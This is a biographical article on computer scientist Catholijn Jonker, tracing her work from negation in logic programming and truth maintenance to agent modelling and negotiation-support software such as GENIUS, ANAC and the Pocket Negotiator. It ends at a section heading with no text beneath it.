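# Catholijn Jonker: from logic programming at Utrecht to interactive intelligence at Delft

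## Logic and negation: Utrecht and Bern, 1985 to 1995

Catholijn Jonker (born 1967) is a Dutch computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence that helps people reason, negotiate and decide. She is professor of Interactive Intelligence at Delft University of Technology and, according to Leiden University's *Catholijn Jonker*, also a part-time professor in Leiden. Her best-known project is the Pocket Negotiator, software that advises a person on what to bid and when to accept an offer.

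Jonker started in logic programming, where a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and a computer derives answers from them. From the fact that Anna is Ben's mother and the rule that every mother is a parent, the computer derives that Anna is Ben's parent. Most of Jonker's later work concerns agents, which are programs that observe, decide and act towards goals. A bargaining agent, for example, receives an offer, compares it with what its user wants and sends a counter-offer. Several interacting agents form a multi-agent system.

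Two Dutch institutions recur in Jonker's career. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) is a society of elected scholars, with a separate Young Academy for researchers at an earlier stage. NWO, the national research funder, awards Vici grants to individual senior researchers.

### Education

In an interview with ICT Research Platform Netherlands, *To me it's always about we* (2024), Jonker recalled that she excelled at mathematics in school but wrongly believed that everyone who studied it became a school teacher. She instead chose computer science at Utrecht University, then a fairly new course that relied heavily on mathematics. She began in 1985 and received her master's degree in 1990. Her Academia Europaea member biography, *Catholijn M. Jonker*, lists her specialisations as logic and parallel and distributed systems. She became interested in artificial intelligence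 during these years. As she remembered it, the field then dealt mostly with knowledge representation and automatic reasoning, and she wanted to know what common-sense reasoning is and how to turn it into something a computer can handle.

Jonker was a doctoral student in the computer science and philosophy departments at Utrecht from 1990 to 1994, according to Academia Europaea. The logician Dirk van Dalen and the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen supervised her dissertation, *Constraints and negations in logic programming* (1994). The best guides to its subject are her preprints and her CV, a 2021 copy of her LinkedIn profile on the Dutch Senate's website. According to the CV, she studied ways to add explicit negation to logic programming.

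### What "not" means in a logic program

The rules of a basic logic program yield only positive conclusions, but people often draw negative ones too. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) gives the timetable as the classic example. A timetable lists only the connections that exist, so a traveller who finds no 10:15 to Utrecht concludes that there is no such train. Under negation as failure, the computer likewise treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it.

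Negation as failure is safe for a timetable, because the list is complete. At a level crossing it can be fatal, which is why logic programmers use the railway as a standard example. Suppose the rule is "cross the tracks if not train". If the driver cannot see down the line, the program cannot derive that a train is coming, so the rule permits crossing even though the program only lacks information about the tracks. A safe rule needs explicit negation, which lets the driver cross only if the program can derive that no train is coming, say from a signal that the line is clear.

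Negation as failure also makes conclusions provisional. In classical logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. But a program with the single rule "r if not s" yields r, since nothing supports s, and if a programmer adds the fact s, the program no longer yields r. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. Apt and Bol connected it with common sense through a stock example in which we conclude that Tweety can fly because we hear that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

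Harder cases arise when rules refer to each other. The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" allow either p to be true and q false or the reverse, with no reason to prefer one. Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf proposed a solution in 1988 and set it out at length in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991). Their well-founded model labels each statement true, false or undefined. A group of statements is unfounded, and therefore false, when every rule for any member either has a condition that already fails or requires a member of the group to be true. Given only "r if not s", s is false because no rule supports it, so r is true. In the earlier example, p and q each depend on the other being false, so neither is unfounded and both stay undefined.

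The definition also covers the rule "p if p". A computer searching for a proof of p loops forever, so the search neither succeeds nor fails. In the well-founded model, p is false because the only rule for p depends on p itself.

In 1989 Van Gelder published the alternating fixpoint, a method for computing the model. Given a guess S at the set of true statements, the method deletes every rule with a condition "not a" where a belongs to S, removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and collects everything that the surviving rules yield. The result is written Γ(S). If the guess is too small, too many rules survive and the result is too large, and vice versa. The method therefore starts from the empty set and applies Γ twice at each step until the set stops growing. The final set T contains the true statements, Γ(T) contains the true and the undefined ones, and statements outside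 Γ(T) are false.

For "r if not s", Γ(∅) and Γ({r}) are both {r}, so r is true and s is false. For the pair, Γ(∅) is {p, q} and Γ({p, q}) is ∅, so T is empty and both statements are undefined. Each application of Γ takes time proportional to the size of the program, and T can grow at most once for each statement, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of statements times the size of the program.

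Jonker worked on the same computation with Gerard Renardel de Lavalette. Their paper, *A tractable algorithm for the wellfounded model*, is number 74 in Utrecht's Logic Group Preprint Series. "Tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. Van Gelder's method was already tractable, and the two aimed to give a concise mathematical development. The general bound on running time has proved hard to improve, although later researchers reached linear time for a wide class of programs whose rules have at most one positive condition each.

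### Truth maintenance systems

Jonker's first papers addressed these questions for truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for beliefs and revise the beliefs when they conflict. Jon Doyle described the classic design in 1979. Such a system keeps track of which conclusions still hold, while a separate program, the problem solver, draws the inferences.

Doyle explained his procedure informally, and Beck (2017) later restated it formally in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*. Each belief is a node, and each reason for a belief is a justification, which consists of an in-list, an out-list and the node it supports. The system labels a node "in" when at least one of its justifications has only "in" nodes on its in-list and only "out" nodes on its out-list. For example, "Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird and not a penguin"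 is a justification with "bird" on the in-list and "penguin" on the out-list, so justifications are equivalent to logic-programming rules. A node may not support itself through a circle of reasons. When a new justification changes a label, the system finds all the nodes that depend on the change, directly or indirectly, resets them to "unknown" and relabels them.

A constraint marks beliefs that cannot all be held together. In Doyle's design, violating a constraint makes a special contradiction node "in", and the system has to make it "out" again. It uses dependency-directed backtracking, following the recorded reasons back from the contradiction until it reaches nodes that were "out" only because they lacked a reason. Then, as Johan de Kleer put it in *An Assumption Based TMS*, it looks for an absent justification whose addition would remove the contradiction. But Beck noted that the added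 justifications can produce a set of beliefs that the original justifications do not support.

Jonker asked what this procedure means, as distinct from what steps it takes. Her preprint *On the semantics of conflict resolution in truth maintenance systems* appeared in March 1991. *Cautious backtracking and well-founded semantics in truth maintenance systems* (Jonker, 1991) applied the well-founded model to backtracking. A chapter on cautious backtracking followed in *Diamonds and Defaults: Studies in Pure and Applied Intensional Logic*, a collection edited by de Rijke (1993) that grew out of a seminar at the University of Amsterdam in 1990 and 1991.

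Jonker and Cees Witteveen of Delft stated the results most fully in *Revision by Expansion in Logic Programs* (Witteveen and Jonker 1992), which they first presented at a workshop of the European AI conference and which appeared in print in 1994. One of its examples has three lines: p is a fact, q holds if p and not r, and q leads to a contradiction. For instance, p could mean "a parcel is due today", r "the couriers are on strike" and q "the parcel arrives today", when the parcel has not in fact arrived. Nothing supports a strike, so the well-founded model makes r false and q true, which violates the constraint in the third line.

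The dominant theory of belief revision at the time, developed by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, would restore consistency by giving up a premise. Witteveen and Jonker argued for adding a premise instead, which can remove a contradiction in nonmonotonic reasoning, though never in classical logic. The contradiction here came from the assumption that r is false, which the program did not state, and the failed constraint is an indirect reason to doubt that assumption.

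Either of two simple additions repairs the program. Adding the fact r makes the strike true and the arrival false. Adding the rule "r if not r" leaves r undefined, and with it q and the contradiction. This weaker addition works in more cases. If the program also contains "q if r", perhaps because another firm delivers during strikes, adding the fact r brings the contradiction back, while "r if not r" still avoids it. The paper proved that a repair by addition exists exactly when every derivation of the contradiction uses at least one "not". A program that consists of the fact p and the constraint "contradiction if p" therefore can't be repaired by addition, and something must be removed.

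This standard is lenient because it accepts a contradiction that is undefined as well as one that is false. Witteveen and Jonker defended it partly for computational reasons. If the contradiction must be false, finding any repair is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Under the lenient standard, a computer can find a repair in quadratic time by withdrawing the assumption of falsehood from every statement that was false in the model.

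That repair usually changes far more than it needs to. Finding the repair with the fewest additions is again NP-hard, as is finding the one that changes the fewest truth values. A compromise that takes little computation is to start with a large repair and try dropping the additions one by one, keeping only those whose removal brings the contradiction back. The result has no superfluous additions, though a different, smaller repair may exist.

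Witteveen and Jonker then judged Doyle's backtracking by these measures. It finds a repair whenever there is one, and it changes only statements involved in the contradiction. But it has to choose which assumption to revise by rule of thumb, preferring those close to the contradiction to leave the earlier reasoning intact. It finishes in cubic time if the first choice works, but a run of bad choices can take exponential time. Different choices also lead to different beliefs.

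Their reconstruction removes the choice by using every assumption that some version of the backtracking could have picked. This set is unique, a computer can find it in linear time, and the complete revision takes cubic time, but the system may suspend belief about more statements than a single well-chosen repair would affect. The "cautious" in Jonker's titles plausibly refers to this policy. For the details, the paper cited her 1991 report, a joint technical report and Witteveen's work with Gerhard Brewka, *Skeptical reason maintenance and belief revision* (1993), so the result came from a small group and not from Jonker alone.

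The contradiction removal semantics of Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, a rival method, fared worse in the comparison. It can revise only statements for which the program has no rules. Suppose a program contains "p if q" and "q if p", with constraints that forbid p or q from being false. Both statements have rules, so the method finds no candidates for revision, although adding support for p and q solves the problem. Witteveen and Jonker also reported that the method is NP-hard. Pereira and his colleagues were already revising it at the time.

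In the railway example, a common way to add explicit negation is to treat "no train" as a separate statement with its own rules, and to add the constraint that "train" and "no train" cannot both be true. A faulty sensor can then make the program derive both, so the program needs a policy for such conflicts. Jonker wrote about the two kinds of "not" in another Utrecht preprint, number 91, *Implicit and explicit negation in logic programming*. The titles don't make clear whether she added explicit negation this way, but her dissertation dealt with both constraints and negation.

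### Bern

Jonker worked for part of this period at the University of Bern's institute for computer science and applied mathematics in Switzerland. Academia Europaea lists her there as a research assistant in 1993, while she was still a doctoral student, and as a postdoc in 1994 and 1995, both in theoretical computer science and logic. It lists her at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam from 1995.

Her CV on the Senate's site omits Bern and dates the Amsterdam post from October 1994. The two jobs may have overlapped for some months, or one of the dates may be slightly off. The academy's list gives only years, which are too imprecise to show which. The postdoc was short either way, and in Amsterdam she turned from the logic of single programs to models of agents.

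## Modelling agents and founding the Young Academy: Amsterdam and Nijmegen, 1995 to 2006

At the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, Jonker joined the Agent Systems Research Group, which designed multi-agent systems and worked on ways to prove that they behave as intended. Academia Europaea lists her as assistant professor from 1995 to 2003, leader of the group from 2000 and associate professor in 2004. TU Delft's *Royal Honours for Catholijn Jonker* gives the same ranks but mentions the leadership only for 2004. In 2000 and 2001, she was also an AI consultant for the European arm of American Management Systems, an IT consultancy.

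Her closest colleagues were Jan Treur and Frances Brazier, both computer scientists at the VU. Academia Europaea's *List of publications Catholijn M. Jonker* contains 28 journal papers from 1999 to 2004, all co-written by Treur and ten by Brazier. In a footnote to the list, Jonker explained that the group put authors in alphabetical order to express comparable contributions, and that she made only one exception before 2005. Brazier therefore comes before Jonker, and Jonker before Treur, and the order does not show who contributed most or who headed the laboratory.

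### Building an agent from parts

The group's main tool was DESIRE ("design and specification of interacting reasoning components"), a framework for designing agents and turning the designs into running programs. Publications on it go back to 1995, about when Jonker arrived. She contributed to what the group built with DESIRE and to the methods for checking the results, but she did not invent the framework. The paper *DESIRE*, by Brazier, Dunin-Keplicz and colleagues, which she did not co-write, describes its use in a system that managed an electricity transmission network in Spain.

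In DESIRE, a designer splits an agent's task into components and, where necessary, splits those further. The smallest components often contain if-then rules like those of a logic program. The designer specifies each component's inputs and outputs. Links carry the output of one component to the input of another, and separate control rules determine when each component starts. A statement inside a component can be true, false or unknown, a distinction Jonker knew well from her work on negation.

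An agent that bargains over a price can have one component that handles messages to and from other agents, another that stores what it knows about them, a third that decides on the next offer and a fourth that keeps track of its own goals. Only the third is specific to bargaining, so a designer who wants an agent that makes appointments can replace it and keep much of the rest. In 2002 Brazier, Jonker and Treur gave an overview of such reusable models in *Principles of Component-Based Design of Intelligent Agents*, covering types of agent, common tasks and patterns of reasoning.

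In one application, Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (1998) designed a system for call centres open day and night. It made appointments with clients based on what the employees knew and when they were free. Each employee had an agent, so that the agents could work out a schedule together when a job needed several people. An extended version of the paper is the earliest journal paper on Jonker's publication list.

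Splitting an agent into components also makes it easier to prove things about its behaviour. Suppose one component always turns a forecast into an estimate of demand within one second, and the next always turns an estimate into an offer within two seconds. If the link between them takes no time, the agent produces an offer within three seconds of every forecast. The proof doesn't depend on how the components work inside, so it still holds if a programmer replaces one with another that has the same property.

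Statements such as "an offer follows every forecast within three seconds" belong to temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with ways to say when something is true. In the group's approach, which it called compositional verification, properties of components imply properties of agents, which in turn imply properties of the whole system.

### Bargaining over electricity

In *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation* (2004), Brazier, Cornelissen and five colleagues, including Jonker and Treur, applied the method to a system for balancing electricity use. They observed that designers hardly ever verify multi-agent systems in practice, partly because the behaviour of many interacting agents is hard to analyse. They made the proof manageable by having the agents follow a strict negotiation protocol, which limits what can happen.

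The system is designed to reduce peaks in demand, which are expensive for an electricity company because it has to run or buy extra capacity for a few hours. One agent acts for the company and one for each customer. When the company's agent foresees a peak, it announces a table of rewards, with a payment for each size of cut in consumption. Each customer's agent replies with the largest cut its owner would accept for the payment offered. The company's agent adds up these cuts and, if the expected peak is still too high, announces better rewards for another round.

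In an invented example, three customers, A, B and C, each expect to use 40 units, 120 in total. The company can comfortably supply 100 and will tolerate 105. It offers rewards for cuts of 10% (4 units) and 20% (8 units), and raises both by €1 each round. A wants at least €1 for the smaller cut and €3 for the larger one, B wants €2 and €5, and C wants €4 and €9.

| Round | Reward for 10% | Reward for 20% | A cuts | B cuts | C cuts | Expected use |
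|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €3 | 20% | nothing | nothing | 112 |
| 2 | €2 | €4 | 20% | 10% | nothing | 108 |
| 3 | €3 | €5 | 20% | 20% | nothing | 104 |

After the third round, expected use is below 105, so the negotiation ends. A and B receive €5 each. C found no offer worth taking and uses electricity as planned.

One thing to prove about such a system is that the negotiation always ends. In the example, the company's agent never lowers a reward, raises the rewards by a fixed amount each round and stops at some maximum. If the customers' agents answer every announcement, the number of rounds is limited. Each of these conditions concerns a single agent, and the designer can trace it to that agent's components. For the company's agent, one component must add up the answers correctly, another must compare the total with the limit, and a third must calculate the next table without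 lowering any reward.

Because rewards never fall, a customer's agent also has no reason to withdraw a cut it has already offered, so expected use never rises from one round to the next. The negotiation could still end with a smaller cut than the company had hoped for, for example if C were the only customer and the company's maximum reward for a 20% cut were €8.

A proof of this kind also does not stop customers from exaggerating. Suppose A pretends to want €6 before cutting anything. Expected use is then still 112 after the third round, and the company has to raise its offer again. In the fourth round A and B each cut 20% for €6, and C cuts 10% for €4. A gains €1, and the company pays €16 instead of €10. Every agent has followed the protocol, and the negotiation has ended as the proof guarantees. Whether people would bargain honestly, or agree to take part at all, is an empirical question.

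The agents in this system bargain in place of people, whereas the later Pocket Negotiator only advises them.

### Trust, animals and cells

The group also applied its methods for specifying and checking the behaviour of designed agents over time to animals and mental processes. A modeller can write rules for how one state leads to another, run them as a simulation and check the resulting timeline, which the group called a trace, for larger patterns.

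Jonker and Treur took up trust in *Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust based on Experiences* (1999). They treated trust as something that an agent updates after each good or bad experience. A simple rule of this kind is

new trust = *d* × old trust + (1 − *d*) × experience,

where trust runs from 0 to 1, a good experience counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly trust changes. With *d* = 0.8, trust of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a good experience and then falls to 0.48 after a bad one. If the bad experience comes first, trust falls to 0.4 and then recovers to 0.52. The agent has had the same two experiences in both cases, but the most recent one weighs more.

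Jonker and Treur defined properties that a rule may or may not have and examined how these relate to each other, rather than arguing for a single correct rule. The rule above satisfies one of these properties, that a better experience never results in lower trust than a worse one would have. It does not satisfy another, that the order of experiences makes no difference. A modeller can also make trust easier to lose than to gain. If *d* is 0.8 after good experiences but 0.5 after bad ones, a single bad experience lowers trust from 0.6 to 0.3, and it takes three good ones to bring it back above 0.6.

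Such properties sound plausible, but plausibility is weak evidence that they hold for people. In *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics*, Jonker, Schalken and colleagues (2004) acknowledged that models of trust usually rested on intuition and common sense, and that nobody had yet checked the earlier properties empirically. They tracked the trust of 238 participants through good and bad experiences and reported that the results verified the properties. Few of the group's models of the mind were tested in this way.

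In *Agent-Based Simulation of Animal Behaviour* (2001), Jonker and Treur used DESIRE to build model animals of increasing complexity, from purely reactive ones to ones that adapt and take account of others, and simulated experiments from the literature on animals. The simplest models differ when an animal sees someone hide food and must wait before going to it. After the wait, a model that reacts only to what it currently perceives has nothing to guide it, but one that stores a belief about where the food is can still find it.

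Jonker and Treur worked with the biochemists Jacky Snoep and Hans Westerhoff and a VU colleague, Wouter Wijngaards, on *Putting Intentions into Cell Biochemistry* (2002). The paper described *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. AI researchers often build agents from these three components, which are roughly what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. *Beliefs, Intentions and DESIRE* had already set out a general agent of this type within the group's framework.

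*E. coli* can live on glucose or lactose, but it prefers glucose and makes few of the enzymes for digesting lactose while glucose is available. Biochemists normally model this with an equation for the speed of each reaction. The agent description replaces most of the reactions with a few rules, such as "make the lactose enzymes if there is lactose and no glucose". A "belief" that there is lactose is a chemical state inside the cell that normally occurs when there is lactose outside, and an "intention" is a state that leads to the production of enzymes. The five ran the model in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, to work out which enzymes the cell would make for a given mix of foods.

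The rules are easier to follow than a large set of equations, and a computer can work through them quickly, but they give less detail about quantities and speeds. A second paper by the same five, *BDI-Modelling of Complex Intracellular Dynamics* (2008), restored some of the timing and added the cell's response to oxygen. In both papers, "belief" and "intention" refer to chemical states with a certain place in a chain of causes, so the description doesn't imply that bacteria have thoughts. It is useful to the extent that it predicts what the cell does.

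### Damasio's theory of consciousness

The most ambitious of these projects was a computer model of part of the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory that consciousness arises from the brain's monitoring of the body. Tibor Bosse, Jonker and Treur presented the model in *Formalisation of Damasio's Theory of Emotion, Feeling and Core Consciousness* (2008), which continued the Amsterdam work although Jonker was by then in Delft.

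Damasio uses everyday words in unusual senses. For him, an emotion is a set of changes in the body and brain in response to something, and the person may be unaware of them. A feeling arises when the brain registers those changes. Core consciousness, or "feeling a feeling", also requires the brain to represent how the thing it perceived has changed the body. Suppose someone hears a sad song. The brain registers the sound and prepares a response, and the heartbeat and breathing change, which is the emotion. The brain then registers the changed body, which is the feeling. The person becomes conscious, in this basic sense, of being moved by the song only when the brain connects the change with it.

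Bosse, Jonker and Treur wrote rules for the small steps and ran them as a simulation. They separately specified properties of the whole process, and a program checked that the simulation had them. For the song, two such properties could be that core consciousness always follows the sound after a certain delay, and that it never occurs without an earlier change in the body. Damasio relies heavily on the idea of one state representing another, so they also defined what this means. A state that represents the changed body, for instance, should occur after such a change and not otherwise. They checked these definitions against the simulation too.

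Formalising a theory in this way can expose its gaps. A programmer has to decide, for example, whether a feeling requires a real change in the body or only the brain's expectation of one, which a prose account can leave open. If the simulation runs as intended, the steps are at least consistent with each other and sufficient to produce the sequence the theory describes.

However, the checks compared the model with the modellers' own specifications, not with measurements of people. A rival theory of consciousness could pass the same kind of check if someone wrote suitable rules for it. To test Damasio's theory, researchers would need observations that could distinguish its predictions from those of its rivals. The simulation is also not evidence of machine consciousness, because "core consciousness" is just the name the modellers gave to one of its states.

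The group also applied the same techniques to records of real behaviour. *Reasoning by Assumption* (2006), which Bosse, Jonker and Treur published in *Cognitive Science*, analyses how people reason when they assume something for the sake of argument and see where it leads. The traces came from people, so the analysis could show whether their reasoning had the specified properties.

### Nijmegen

Radboud University Nijmegen made Jonker professor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science in 2004, when she was 37. The chair was at the Nijmegen Institute for Cognition and Information, now part of the Donders Institute. According to her LinkedIn CV, she left the VU in August 2004 and started in Nijmegen the next month, but the footnote in her publication list puts her at the VU until 2005, so she may have kept a link with Amsterdam. She did keep her collaborators there, and Treur co-authored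 all four of her journal papers listed for 2005.

She stayed in Nijmegen for two years. Her CV lists her subjects there as cognitive artificial intelligence, decision processes during negotiation and support tools for crisis management. Her work on crises drew on the Amsterdam methods, and she published several papers on it with VU researchers in 2008 and 2009. One dealt with the automated verification of disaster plans, and another with traces of real incidents. For example, a plan might require the control room to alert the hospitals within ten minutes of a major accident. If this requirement is written in temporal logic, a computer can check it against the log of an actual emergency. Negotiation later became her main subject in Delft.

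### De Jonge Akademie

In 2005 KNAW set up De Jonge Akademie, its Young Academy, and Jonker became the first chair. It has fifty members from many disciplines, all of whom joined less than ten years after receiving their doctorates, according to KNAW's *Young Academy*. Jonker had received hers in 1994, eleven years earlier, so the rule may have been slightly different for the first members. De Jonge Akademie operates within KNAW but has its own programme and takes its own positions. The two work together mainly on projects and advice. One of De Jonge Akademie's aims is to bring researchers into contact with other disciplines.

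Jonker wrote in her CV that she set up the Young Academy with the other members, and that they chose three main streams of work: interdisciplinary research, research and government, and research and society. Interdisciplinary research suited Jonker, who had already published with biochemists and written about theories of the mind. She called the chance to work with researchers from so many fields "fantastic".

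The sources differ on how long she was chair. Academia Europaea's biography gives 2005 to 2006 in its list of positions and 2005 to 2007 in its list of honours. Her CV combines her time as chair and as a member in one entry for 2005 to 2010, the same years De Jonge Akademie gives for her membership.

Also in 2005, the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities elected Jonker a member. The society, founded in Haarlem in 1752, is the oldest learned society in the Netherlands and admits members only by nomination.

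## Negotiation software and human-machine teams: Delft, 2006 to 2016

Jonker moved to Delft University of Technology in September 2006 to lead the group now called Interactive Intelligence. Biographies use that name for the whole period, but the group was first called Man-Machine Interaction. The university's repository lists *Negotiation dynamics* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2007) under the old name. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) still gave that name as its Delft authors' affiliation when the article went online in September 2012, so TU Delft probably changed the name in late 2012 or later.

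At the end of 2007 NWO awarded Jonker a Vici grant of €1.5 million for software that supports human negotiators. Her application, *The Pocket Negotiator, synergy between man and machine* (Jonker, 2007), cited the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who had written that fewer than 4% of managers reach win-win outcomes when tested, and that two parties who want the same thing on an issue fail to notice it half the time.

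Programs could already negotiate better than people in narrow domains where someone had specified the issues and preferences beforehand. In a real job negotiation, however, the parties first have to work out what they want and what else they could bargain over. Jonker judged that software could not do this alone, because the task requires general knowledge of the world and people are not always aware of their own interests. She proposed that the software search through possible deals and suggest bids, while the user supplied the background knowledge and talked to the other party.

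TU Delft credits the grant with three tangible results: GENIUS, a test environment for negotiating agents; ANAC, a yearly competition between such agents; and the Pocket Negotiator itself.

### How the software scores a deal

All three use the same measure of how good a deal is for one party. Each issue has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each possible outcome on an issue has a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The utility of a deal is the sum of each issue's weight times the value of its outcome.

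Suppose an employee and an employer bargain over salary and days off. The employee wants more of both, and the employer wants to give less. The employee weights salary 0.3 and days off 0.7, and the employer does the reverse.

| Deal | Employee's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Employee wins on days off, employer on salary | 0.7 | 0.7 |
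| Employee wins on salary, employer on days off | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both sides do better if each wins on the issue it cares about most than if they meet halfway, even though meeting halfway looks fair. The resulting deal is "Pareto optimal", meaning that neither side can gain anything without the other losing. The last row shows the same trade in the wrong direction, which can happen if the two sides misjudge each other's priorities.

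In practice, the outcome on one issue often affects the value of another, and a simple sum does not capture this. A lease car, for example, is worth less to someone who works from home. Jonker worked on such dependencies with Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov, but the 2011 competition and the Pocket Negotiator used the simple sum.

### GENIUS and the 2011 competition

In GENIUS, a researcher defines the issues, weights and values of a negotiation and lets agents bargain with each other, in single sessions or tournaments. The system stores earlier agents and scenarios, so researchers can test new agents against the best existing ones. Baarslag and colleagues explained that researchers had mostly used their own set-ups and often tested their agents against simple opponents, so their results were hard to compare.

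ANAC, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, began in 2010 alongside AAMAS, an international conference on agents and multi-agent systems. Its goals included comparing strategies objectively and building a research community, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010-2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015). Seven teams entered in the first year, and 18 from six countries entered in 2011.

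In the 2011 competition, two agents took turns making offers for up to three minutes. Each knew the issues and the possible outcomes, but not its opponent's weights, values or strategy. If they reached no deal, both scored zero. In some scenarios, delay also reduced the utility of a deal, which was multiplied by *d* to the power *t*, where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. In a scenario about buying a laptop, *d* was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.8 at the start was worth 0.52 halfway through.

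Every team submitted an agent and a scenario. In the qualifying round, each agent negotiated with every other agent in all 18 scenarios and in both roles, for a total of 5,508 sessions, and the organisers ran the whole round three times. The best eight agents went on to a final with eight scenarios, which ranged from three possible deals to 390,625. Baarslag and colleagues ran the final 30 times for their analysis.

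HardHeaded, from a Delft team, won with an average utility of 0.749. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, came second with 0.740, and the third agent scored 0.686. Jonker, Tim Baarslag and Hindriks had entered Nice Tit-for-Tat, an agent that answers concessions with concessions. It came seventh with 0.678, but the differences between fourth and seventh place were not statistically significant.

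HardHeaded was a fairly simple agent that lowered its demands on a preset schedule and conceded little until late. Against a test opponent that steadily conceded, it moved only 4% of the distance from its own best deal to the opponent's best. Agents that conceded less generally scored higher against that opponent, and differences in how much they conceded accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. Against an opponent that never moved, the figure was only 20%, and conceding more tended to help a little, since the alternative was no deal.

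The winner, HardHeaded, depended on its opponents to concede. In one scenario, an electricity company negotiated with a large consumer, much as in the system Jonker had worked on in Amsterdam. When HardHeaded played a copy of itself in this scenario, the two never reached agreement and both scored zero. Games between copies did not count in the competition.

Baarslag and colleagues therefore examined how far an agent's success depended on its opponents. For all 6,435 possible mixes of eight agents drawn from the finalists, with repeats allowed, they checked whether any one team would gain by switching to another finalist's strategy. Because a tournament score is an average of results against single opponents, they could calculate the scores for every mix from 64 pairings. When they averaged over all scenarios, only one mix was stable, with seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit-for-Tat.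 A series of best switches led from 37% of the mixes to this one, and from the rest to a cycle of mixes in which HardHeaded always scored highest.

Gahboninho was robust because it first tested its opponent. If the opponent seemed to adapt, Gahboninho held firm, and otherwise it conceded to avoid a breakdown.

The competition favoured some strategies for reasons that have little to do with human bargaining. Most teams submitted small scenarios in which a good deal for both sides was easy to find, and this helped agents that conceded little. The agents could also exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, so several did well by trying offers at random, which no human negotiator could do. Several of the article's authors had also entered agents, though using scenarios from all the teams limited the organisers' influence on the result.

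### Bidding, modelling and accepting

A ranking of complete agents does not show which part of an agent accounts for its score. TheNegotiator, another finalist from Delft, had no model of its opponent, yet did about as well as Nice Tit-for-Tat, which had an elaborate one. Nice Tit-for-Tat's model may have helped little, or a weakness elsewhere in the agent may have cancelled out its benefits.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, with two of the makers of TheNegotiator, addressed this problem in a 2012 paper on "decoupling" negotiating agents. They split an agent into three parts. The bidding strategy sets how much utility the agent demands at each moment. The opponent model estimates what the other party wants. The acceptance condition determines when the agent accepts an offer.

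In the job example, suppose up to seven extra days off are negotiable and the employee's bidding strategy currently sets a target utility of 0.7. The employee would get exactly 0.7 from either all seven days with no pay rise or four days with the full rise. The first offer would give the employer 0.7 and the second only about 0.13, so an agent with a good opponent model would propose the first, which the employer is far more likely to accept. If the employer then offers a deal worth 0.65 to the employee, the acceptance condition determines whether the agent accepts it or holds out for more.

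Once the parts are separate, researchers can recombine them. Ten bidding strategies, five opponent models and four acceptance conditions make 200 agents, and a researcher can change one part while keeping the other two fixed. Baarslag's doctoral thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop* (2014), came out of this work. Jonker and Hindriks supervised it, according to TU Delft's *Pocket Negotiator*.

### The Pocket Negotiator

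The same parts can advise a person. *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* (Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that supports a user through private preparation, joint exploration with the other party, bidding and closing.

Few people can say offhand that days off have a weight of 0.7 for them, because people form many of their preferences only when they think about the subject. The Pocket Negotiator therefore starts with the interests behind a person's demands, such as family life or wealth. The user sets the importance of each interest with a slider, then ticks the issues it affects and indicates how strongly. The software calculates each issue's weight by multiplying each interest's weight by the issue's weight within that interest and adding up the results.

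For example, an employee might give family life a weight of 0.5, spare time 0.3 and wealth 0.2. Spare time depends only on days off, and wealth only on salary. Family life depends 0.8 on days off and 0.2 on salary, since children cost money. The weight of days off is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the weight of salary is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Jonker and colleagues proved that a deal gets the same score whether the software works through the interests or uses the combined weights. The proof regroups the terms of a sum, so it guarantees that the translation loses nothing, but not that the original numbers were right. Users move a slider to show that one thing matters more than another, and the software treats the slider's position as an exact number, so an imprecise setting can change the advice. With weights of 0.7 for days off and 0.3 for salary, a deal with all the days off and no rise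 scores 0.7, while one with the full rise and 40% of the days off scores 0.58. If the employee's true weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the second deal is better, by 0.67 to 0.55.

The user also fills in a profile for the other party, which the software can update by counting the outcomes that party repeatedly requests. During the bidding, the user types in each offer received. The software plots the possible deals by their estimated utility for both sides and marks the Pareto-optimal ones. On request, it suggests a counter-offer, which the user can change before making it, and advises whether to accept the latest offer. The estimates depend on the profile of the other party, so an inaccurate profile can make a poor trade look good for both sides.

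To test the Pocket Negotiator, Jonker and colleagues had people negotiate against an agent called Deniz, half with the software's support and half without. In most cases those with support reached a utility at least as high as those without, and most participants found the software useful. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. Both groups used the same preference profiles and bargained with a program, so the test provides little evidence of whether the software represents people's own preferences accurately or helps them negotiate with another person.

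That second task had been a large part of the original plan. In 2007 Jonker wanted a component to help users cope with their own emotions and the other party's, perhaps by recognising emotions in images or speech. The architecture described ten years later has no such component, though her group pursued the subject separately, for instance with virtual-reality negotiation training.

### Would people use it, and should it lie?

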